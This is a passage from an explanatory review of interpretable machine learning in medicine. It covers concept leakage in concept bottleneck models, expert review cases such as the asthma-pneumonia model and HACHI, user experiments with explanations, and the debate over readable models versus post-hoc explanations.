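This happens because a ratio doesn't depend on scale. A heart that contracts from 120 mL to 60 mL has an ejection fraction of 50%, and so does one that contracts from 1.2 mL to 0.6 mL. Han and Kim trained the model only on ejection fraction, so nothing in the training favored the first pair. More generally, if a change to the intermediate values leaves the output the same, training on the output can't rule that change out. For a similar reason, REFINE's forecasts don't determine its split.

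Multiplying all the predicted volumes by 50 wouldn't correct them, because the scale can be wrong by a different factor for each patient. The largest predicted full volume was also only 1.25 times the smallest, so even after scaling, a badly enlarged heart would look much like a normal one, and cardiologists use the full volume to detect enlargement. The predicted contracted volumes varied more, from 0.6 to 1.4 mL, so they must account for most of the differences in predicted ejection fraction. The value labelled "end-systolic volume" is therefore closer to a measure of ejection fraction.

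Han and Kim first tried to fix this by also penalising errors in the ratio of the two volumes. That penalty turned out to be identical to the one for ejection fraction, since the ratio is just one minus the ejection fraction. The concept error looked low throughout training, but the scale was still missing. Next they added the error of both volumes in millilitres to the training objective:

| | Trained on ejection fraction only | With volumes in millilitres |
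|---|---|---|
| Error in ejection fraction (points) | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| Error in full volume (mL) | 89.8 | 25.8 |
| Error in contracted volume (mL) | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Spread of full volumes (true: 45.7 mL) | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Spread of contracted volumes (true: 35.7 mL) | 0.1 | 19.6 |
| Correlation for contracted volume | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on volumes in millilitres restored about half of the true spread and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Giving the millilitres more weight didn't improve the volumes further. Han and Kim suspect that the remaining compression comes from resizing every video to the same grid, which removes the heart's physical size from the input, but they haven't shown this. The last row of the table shows that the correlation for contracted volume hardly changed, even though the first model's volumes were wrong by a factor of about fifty. Researchers usually check concepts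 by correlation, which can miss errors this large.

### Finding patients with respiratory distress syndrome

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often don't record as a diagnosis, so researchers studying it must first find the patients who had it. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model to find them, using the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. A clinician had reviewed each patient's records and judged that 1,030 of the patients had ARDS.

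The first version of the model predicts 14 concepts from laboratory values and other recorded data. Twelve are scores for how badly organs such as the lungs and kidneys are failing, and two describe earlier lung disease. This version identified 69% of patients correctly, about the same as a random forest on the same data (70%). For the second version, a language model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes, such as whether they suggested pneumonia or heart failure. Narain and colleagues fed the answers directly into the head, and accuracy rose to 79%. A random forest with the same answers also reached 79%, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here.

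The design is appealing because a doctor can trace a wrong diagnosis to the error that caused it, which would be very hard in a random forest. For one patient, one of the language model's answers wrongly indicated a cardiac arrest, so the second version missed the syndrome. Correcting that answer alone restored the right diagnosis.

The concepts' names can be misleading. Experts found pneumonia in only 56% of the patients whose notes supposedly suggested it, yet adding this concept alone raised accuracy to 76%. One of the eight questions is whether the notes suggest ARDS, which is the label itself, and the clinician had used the notes to assign the labels.

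The test of interventions is also weak. Narain and colleagues edited concepts only for patients whom the model had misclassified. In the first version, inserting the true values of several concepts corrected 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Inserting the average over all patients instead corrected 26 and 40. An average contains no information about the individual patient, so these corrections don't show that the head uses the concepts sensibly. A fair test would also count the correct predictions that the same edits made wrong.

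Narain and colleagues conclude that the added concepts reduce leakage. Their main evidence is a rise in the mutual information between true and predicted labels, but this measures accuracy rather than leakage. They also report Parisini and colleagues' scores for each of the 14 concepts. On average, ICL fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while CTL rose from 0.012 to 0.020. Narain and colleagues regard the two CTL results as similar, which would support their conclusion. If the rise is real, Parisini and colleagues' rule is inconclusive because the two scores moved in opposite directions.

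### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is to train the two steps independently and pass only yes-or-no answers to the head. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in such models, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes-or-no concepts still leaked, though less. The head can use only what the named concepts contain, so accuracy suffers if they leave out something important. The head also can't distinguish an encoder output of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

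Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep graded values but add a penalty. They point out that ordinary training requires each value to predict its concept without requiring it to exclude anything else. Their penalty pulls the value towards a fixed target that depends only on the true concept, such as 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. To measure leakage, they chose factors that affect the label but aren't among the concepts, and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the values removed beyond what the true concepts already explain. These are the results for computer-generated shapes and for photographs of birds:

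| Model | Leakage, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The penalty reduces leakage on the shapes, but the second row shows that a low leakage score can be misleading. The named concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 30% there, yet with the weak penalty, the remaining 2.5% of leakage was enough to bring accuracy back to 100%. On the birds, even the strong penalty removed little more than a third of the leakage.

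Adding the missing concepts addresses the cause, but only if somebody can identify and label them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this with drawings of robots whose types were determined by a rule they had written. With all the relevant concepts, a concept bottleneck model reached 92.0% accuracy after perfect corrections, compared with 88% for a black-box network. They then used a list of concepts that annotators might have made from a limited sample. The list omitted some foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model correctly classified 77% of the robots with an omitted shape and 92% of the rest. Three architectures that let extra information from the image through didn't beat the black box either.

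When an image-and-text model labelled the concepts automatically, correcting all of them lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the encoder's graded values with its own yes-or-no answers, so that a 0.7 became a 1. This changed none of the encoder's answers, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, because the head had been relying on the extra information in the graded values. Any developer can run this check in minutes without true concept labels.

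### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage benign if the leaked information makes up for the missing concepts and each concept's own information sits in a separate part of the representation that a user can change without destroying the rest.

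To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the error in the label after every concept has been set to its true value. The head then has to use corrected concepts well. The main test used photographs of birds with 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed values next to the 22 named ones, and the other was an independently trained model without leakage:

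| | With 500 unnamed values | Without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC on the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the model without leakage. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared about as many (4.5). Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections unless they have this kind of training.

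These results show that corrections can still be useful despite leakage. A gain of 26 percentage points is also hard to give up, particularly if nobody would use the model without it. The evidence about reading the model is weaker. The overlap was similar when Espinosa Zarlenga compared more or fewer than five weights, but it shows only which values get the largest weights. It doesn't measure how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones.

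The concepts fully account for the output of a model that uses nothing else, even though they may not fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. With the leaky model, a reader who sees only the concepts can't reconstruct the output. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that an incomplete concept set can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage, but this conflates explaining the model's output with explaining the bird's species.

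If the unnamed values are separate from the named concepts and the head is linear, a developer can at least show how much the unnamed values matter. For each patient, the program could print their total contribution next to that of the named concepts. In the biopsy example, suppose the named concepts add 0.3 to the log-odds in favour of chemotherapy and the unnamed values add 2. The oncologist would see that tumour grade has little to do with the recommendation, and could order a scan to check whether the cancer has spread. If the value for tumour grade also encoded the information in the unnamed values, the printout would attribute the whole 2.3 to the named concepts.

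## Whether people catch errors by inspecting a model

A coefficient or named concept can reveal a fault only if someone looks at it and recognises what is wrong. Developers and clinical experts can spend hours reviewing a model before anyone uses it, and can retrain it if needed. A doctor on a ward sees one prediction for one patient and must quickly decide whether to follow it. The evidence on expert review comes mostly from case histories, some of them striking. Randomised experiments have studied people making decisions, and their results are weaker.

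### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

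Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records. Patients with asthma died less often than other patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their death rate.

The team knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They chose logistic regression anyway because they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the negative weight and change it by hand.

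Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model with ten pairwise terms to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression. The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate curve also revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as 0.

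This is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern, though it is only one case, reported by people who develop such models. The asthma rule was also easy to spot, and Caruana (2017) says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a medical background to question it. The team missed the chest-pain pattern even though they had a regression with readable weights. Caruana attributes this to the rule program never producing a rule about chest pain.

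He also argues that whether such a pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model will be used. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep the asthma effect, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. A reviewer therefore has to know what the model is for, as well as what it has learned.

### Four rounds of review

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that makes expert review part of the training. HACHI builds a kind of concept bottleneck model. A language model reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers them for every patient. A penalised logistic regression then estimates each patient's risk from the answers. The program repeatedly swaps questions in and out to raise the AUC. Clinicians and data scientists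 then review the questions, the weights and the misclassified patients, change the instructions and run the program again.

One task concerned children who arrive at an emergency department with a head injury. A CT scan can show whether the brain is injured, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. Feng and colleagues started with 400 children who had a traumatic brain injury and 400 who didn't, from a hospital's Oakland and Mission Bay campuses. They allowed the model five questions. (The Glasgow Coma Scale, or GCS, measures how conscious a patient is.)

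| Round | Questions and weights | AUC | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions GCS 1.23, free of seizures 1.10 | 0.92 | Leaked scan results, note-writing style |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal GCS and aged 2 or over 1.50, seizures 1.04, changed mental state 0.82, cranial nerves working normally −0.65 | 0.90 | A normal GCS raises the risk |
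| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34, earlier mild brain injury 1.41, bruise at the back of the head 1.21, changed vision 1.07, intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 | Poor accuracy at Mission Bay |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58, changed mental state 0.73, headache 0.25, injury to the head 0.08, walking normally −0.22 | 0.91 | – |

The "brain bleed" question revealed a data leak. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan, so a model that helps decide whom to scan can't rely on that information. The team had left out notes written after the scan to prevent this, but many of the children had come from another emergency department, which had already diagnosed the injury. Removing every child with earlier scan results left 304 of the 400 cases. The leak had raised the first model's AUC, so checking accuracy alone would not have exposed it.

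The reviewers didn't catch every error at once. In the first model, being free of seizures raised the predicted risk, which makes little clinical sense, but it isn't one of the two major problems Feng and colleagues describe for that round. They addressed coefficients with the wrong sign only after the next round.

Reading the weights didn't reveal the gap between the campuses either. The team found it by calculating the AUC separately for each campus, which gave 0.93 in Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. The same check can be run on a black box. The third model's questions give no sign of the gap, and a large weight on loss of consciousness looks sensible.

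The readable questions did help explain the gap. Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well in Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, but not at Mission Bay. Oakland also supplied three times as many patients. After the team gave the two campuses equal weight, the AUC stayed at 0.93 in Oakland and rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay. The Mission Bay figures are rough because that campus contributed at most about 176 children, before the team set any aside for training.

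In a second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery, the reviewers noticed that all ten questions in the first model concerned the patient and none concerned the operation, which often matters more. Once the team told the program to consider both, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and more precise questions brought it to 0.73. On patients from later months, the three models had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. Such a gap would be much harder to notice in a forest with hundreds of inputs than in a list of ten questions.

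Feng and colleagues did not include a comparison team working without the readable questions, so nobody knows how many of these faults ordinary checks would have found. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, some of whom are members of the HACHI team, concede that the benefit is hard to measure. They add that the team might have caught the leak earlier if everyone had been able to see the timing of the notes during data extraction. Each round of review took only one to two hours. Both tasks used old records from a single institution, and the models still need testing on new patients as they arrive.

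### Forcing the expected sign

After the second round, HACHI accepted a question only if its weight had the sign the language model predicted on clinical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90 and the weights now looked reasonable. Whether the model had improved depends on why the sign had been wrong.

Feng and colleagues don't explain why a normal GCS raised the predicted risk, but the first round suggests a possible reason. In that round, any mention of the scale raised the predicted risk, and a note that records a normal score also mentions the scale. If staff mostly write the score down when they are worried about a child, the second model had learned the same note-writing habit, and dropping the question was right. But a sign rule catches an artefact only when its sign is unexpected, and the leaked brain bleed had the sign any doctor would expect.

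Reversing the sign of the asthma weight is clearly safer, but the new weight can't be estimated from the data. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, 5% of similar patients with asthma die in intensive care, and 25% of those with asthma would die if sent home. If nobody with asthma was sent home, the records contain the 5% but not the 25%, and the fitted weight on asthma is −0.75. Changing it to +0.75 raises the predicted risk to 19%, but the records give no reason to prefer 19% to 15% or 40%. The edited model will also do worse when tested on these records, because it predicts 19% for a group in which 5% died. Accuracy on old records therefore can't confirm that a correction is right, and this applies to HACHI's unchanged AUC too.

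A weight's sign can also look wrong even when the data and the model are sound, as with suppressor variables. In the earlier example of overlapping questions, feelings of worthlessness correlated at 0.3 with the outcome but had a weight of −0.28 once low mood was in the model. Requiring a positive weight would remove the item and lower the weight of mood from 0.72 to 0.50. The table would look more sensible, but the correlation between forecast and outcome would fall slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50.

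Unexpected signs can be very common. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) examines models that predict whether bladder cancer will return. When the researchers edited patients' records to make carcinoma in situ (a flat, high-grade form of the cancer) worse, XGBoost's predicted risk fell in 90.2% of cases. Logistic regression gave this feature a negative weight in all 50 training runs. The researchers then trained a model constrained so that its predicted risk can't fall as any of seven features gets worse, and the share of reversals dropped to zero. The constraint guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that the constrained model is closer to the truth.

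In the raw data, the number of tumours was associated with recurrence in the expected direction, yet adding tumours lowered XGBoost's prediction in 19.7% of cases. The paper treats this as decisive evidence that the model wasn't just reproducing a reversed pattern in the data. The raw association rules out a simple reversal, but not an effect of overlap, since worthlessness also has a positive association with the outcome and a negative weight.

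Correcting a model by hand is easiest to defend where data are scarce and medical knowledge is firm. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing the curves of additive models. In one of its examples, patients over 100 appear less likely to die of pneumonia than patients twenty years younger. Caruana and colleagues saw a similar drop in their age curve and attributed it to the small number of very old patients. Flattening the curve at those ages probably removes noise, and it affects few people.

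A sign rule would make no sense for REFINE's decoder, because its weights can be negative even when every association in the data is positive. Forcing them to be positive would stop the decoder from cancelling B, which would spoil the forecasts. A reviewer should instead check whether each of the patient's answers has a positive or negative effect.

### A clear formula and its mistakes

HACHI's reviewers were looking for faults, but people who use a model to make a decision have to notice its faults while making that decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants could see the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions, which were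 the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is a fair test of understanding. But they followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected that price less than those who couldn't.

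This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other, participants had estimated each price themselves before they learned anything about the model, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared in the last experiment for participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartment. They suggest programs should flag unusual cases, ask for the user's own judgement first and perhaps hide the formula until the user asks for it.

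The researchers easily saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this flaw to design the trap. The formula helped them search for a weakness but hindered people who were trying to price an apartment. For a clinic, this suggests showing the coefficients to whoever approves the model and warning the doctor when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

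### Concepts that users can correct

A formula applies to every case, but a concept bottleneck model also shows what it detected in this one, and the user can check that directly. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this helps 705 lay participants with two tasks, neither of them medical. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. These are the participants' accuracies:

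| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. For birds, only the versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but they weren't significantly better than the answer alone. The averages in the table therefore don't establish that adding concepts helps more than giving the answer alone.

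Stronger evidence that inspecting a model helps people catch errors comes from the emails the model misclassified. On these, participants who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. This 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy because the model misclassified only two out of ten emails.

On the bird task, people who used the controls did best. About a third of those who could change concepts never did so in either task. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that is barely statistically significant. This comparison removes passive participants from one group but not the other, so part of the gain may reflect motivation. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But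 careful people may have had more to gain from looking closely at a photograph than from rereading an email.

People were more likely to change a concept that the model had got wrong than one it had got right. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged, even though the researchers had chosen photographs in which every feature was clearly visible. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, and people were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes than on the others.

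Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when users find the task hard, the concepts are easy to recognise, and users interact with them. These conditions are plausible, but the bird task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts than the email task, so the experiments can't separate the effects of familiarity and clarity. If clear concepts matter most, psychiatry will be a difficult setting, because deciding whether a patient is suspicious is more like judging the tone of an email than checking a bird for stripes.

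Participants who changed concepts trusted the system less than those who saw only its answer, giving it lower ratings when asked whether it could outperform a novice, presumably because they had seen more of its errors. Their ratings were lower even in the bird task, where they made better decisions. A developer who used this rating to choose between the two designs for that task would have picked the less useful one.

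### Clinicians and explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment on this question. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible for each. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with those from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

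The heat maps should have made the bias obvious. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted bones instead of lungs. With no help from a model, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
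|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on its predictions. The survey was online, and clinicians might be more careful with a real patient. It also tested only heat maps, not coefficients or named concepts. A heat map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, but the clinician still has to work out that highlighted bones mean the prediction is based on age. A line such as "aged 80 or over: +2" would be harder to misread.

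A later experiment with specialists also found little benefit from adding a heat map to a model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so even the small gain might come from practice. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

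Clinicians do say that they like explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians to assess a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five invented patients, the clinicians saw an attribution, a counterfactual showing which changes would take the patient out of the high-risk group, and a rule giving conditions that were enough to keep the patient in it. The clinicians then rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement):

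| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's five most important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The last row counts changes to the clinicians' rankings rather than agreement. Each clinician ranked the five features that best indicated the patient's risk before seeing any explanation, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. Attributions did best on every measure, but most of the differences in the ratings were no longer significant when Brown and colleagues asked for ratings again at the end.

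None of these measures shows that anyone made a better decision. The clinicians rated their own understanding, and nobody asked them to predict what the network would do for another patient, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked their participants to do with a model for apartments. A revised ranking shows that an explanation changed a clinician's mind, but there was no correct ranking to compare it with. Brown and colleagues nevertheless write that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions by highlighting important features. There is better support for their warning that explanations can make decisions worse when the prediction is wrong.

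Their design couldn't detect that problem. The network rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk, so the clinicians never had a reason to reject a prediction. In Jabbour's experiment, predictions were systematically biased in three of the six cases that included them, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), so an explanation that increased trust in those predictions would have done harm.

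## The dispute in medicine over interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

Medical researchers draw conflicting lessons from experiments like these. Some want hospitals to use only models that people can read. Others would stop asking for explanations and rely on testing. A third group defends explanations as imperfect but useful.

### Explanations as approximations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for readable models. She calls a model a black box if its formula is a trade secret or is too complicated for anyone to understand. For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, she wants models that are readable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. Any separate explanation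 must therefore be wrong for some inputs, she argues, and users can't tell which ones.

Her example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions from race. That explanation would be wrong, because the first model doesn't use race.

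This argument applies to explanations that imitate a model, but not to SHAP, which uses the model itself to compute an average over many comparisons. That average can be exactly right. A true statement about a model can also be much shorter than the model, such as "this forest never uses the patient's sex". So the argument doesn't prove that every explanation is false.

Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. A heat map can show which part of a photograph a network relied on, but the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" may look almost the same. Similarly, a SHAP value may not show whether changing an input would change the forecast. In the small-tree example, Carla's bad sleep got a positive SHAP value, although sleeping better would not have changed her forecast.

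Rudin suggests two rules. One would forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of readable models on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the ban more strictly, requiring the user of a black box to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. This is rarely possible to prove, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. The reporting rule would be far easier to enforce, because complying only takes an extra experiment.

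### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations.

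Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They say after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They want regulators to assess how well a system performs when its intended users use it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier systems. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. For these they would use a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate.

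Babic and colleagues compare a medical model to an approved drug, which many doctors trust without knowing the details of its trials. Doctors have also long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals demand different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because somebody has to control the ways the machines can fail. A prediction model, unlike aspirin, may also stop working when a hospital changes how its staff write notes, so one successful trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug.

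Testing and inspection also catch different faults. No validation on similar records would have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data as a fault. A trial could have exposed the danger, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. Cinà and colleagues note more generally that inspection lets developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. They add that nobody has to choose between inspection and testing, since every model should be thoroughly evaluated by default.

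Critics have called the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model may lead to more deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) answer in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that patients benefit only through what clinicians do with a prediction, so a less accurate model that clinicians can read might lead to better health. This is possible, but experiments with users give it little support. In the apartment-price studies, seeing a model's coefficients made people worse at correcting its largest error.

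### What an approximate explanation can do

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that after-the-fact explanations don't reproduce a model's calculation, but argues that people can still learn from them, much as scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. It cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

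This standard is useful because anyone can test it and because an exact formula can fail it. In the two-item example, someone who used REFINE's decoder to predict how a worse mood answer would change the sleep forecast would get the direction wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists looking for lung lesions. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the model's predictions, and they were more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. But in Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The results may differ because a heat map of a possible lesion shows the radiologist where to look again, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to recognise that the whole prediction was unsound.

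The claim that explanations help doctors justify their decisions is weaker. Hatherley and colleagues would combine an explanation with facts about the model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, but those facts could justify relying on the model even without the explanation. In a note, they describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really protecting his own position. He gives a good reason, but he would still refuse if the money arrived. Similarly, a doctor who reads that a patient's answer about sleep drove a forecast will expect the forecast to change when she corrects a typing error in that answer, but it may not change if the explanation is unfaithful.

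Defenders of after-the-fact explanations ask why software's explanations should meet a higher standard than those of doctors, who often rationalise their judgements too. But a hospital can rerun a model thousands of times to check an explanation, which it can't do with a doctor, so it makes sense to run those checks.

Cinà and colleagues trace the doubts about explanations for individual patients mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. A doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't be sure that the network recognised a kidney. Inputs in health records have clear meanings, so if an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, the doctor can judge whether that makes sense. This is a fair point about tables, though suppressor variables show that her judgement may still be mistaken.

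The case for interpretability also depends heavily on whether a clinician reviews the model's recommendations before they affect the patient. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that autonomous recommendations undermine several legal precedents on medical negligence, and want interpretability to have priority alongside testing. Blackman (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

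### Where a two-step model falls

Babic and colleagues call a model interpretable if the function that explains a prediction is the same one that produced it. REFINE's decoder meets this condition because its coefficients are part of the calculation, so Rudin's argument about approximations doesn't apply to it. But the decoder is preceded by a random forest, a type of model that Hatherley and colleagues list among the black boxes. With hundreds of trees, the forest also fits Rudin's definition of a black box.

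Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, reject a sharp division between interpretable and explained models. They describe any model as a chain of transformation steps and place models on a continuum from opaque to clear. REFINE has an opaque step, the forest, followed by a clear one. Every answer passes through the forest before it affects a forecast, so having one clear step doesn't make REFINE half transparent.

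Several objections to explained black boxes therefore apply to the forest:

- **Missing detail.** A stabilised value doesn't show how the forest arrived at it.
- **Knowledge from outside the data.** Rudin points out that users of a black box can't tell how far to adjust its output for something it didn't consider. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient slept badly because of building work next door has no way to tell how much to take off the stabilised value.
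- **Tracing mistakes.** Babic and colleagues note that modern systems often have several parts, each of which may be a black box, so an investigator has to piece together partial explanations. With REFINE, she would have to analyse the forest and the decoder together.

Rudin also objects that models with many inputs are prone to typing errors, but this matters less for REFINE, which has fewer inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, requires more than 130. If staff mistype 1% of them, she calculates, more than half of the forms will contain an error. REFINE uses 19 items plus age and sex, so the same error rate would affect about 19% of patients.

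An exact table can also produce "ersatz understanding", a term meant for after-the-fact explanations. A reader who mistakes the weight on stabilised sleep for the effect of the sleep answer will wrongly think she understands the model. SHAP values for an ordinary forest at least refer to the patient's answers, which are the kind of input that Cinà and colleagues think a clinician can check.

If the forest makes REFINE a black box, Rudin's ban would rule it out wherever a readable model performs as well. That would include the two datasets on which the GAM predicted better, if its hundreds of curves count as readable. Strobl has already met the milder reporting rule by publishing the comparison with the GAM.

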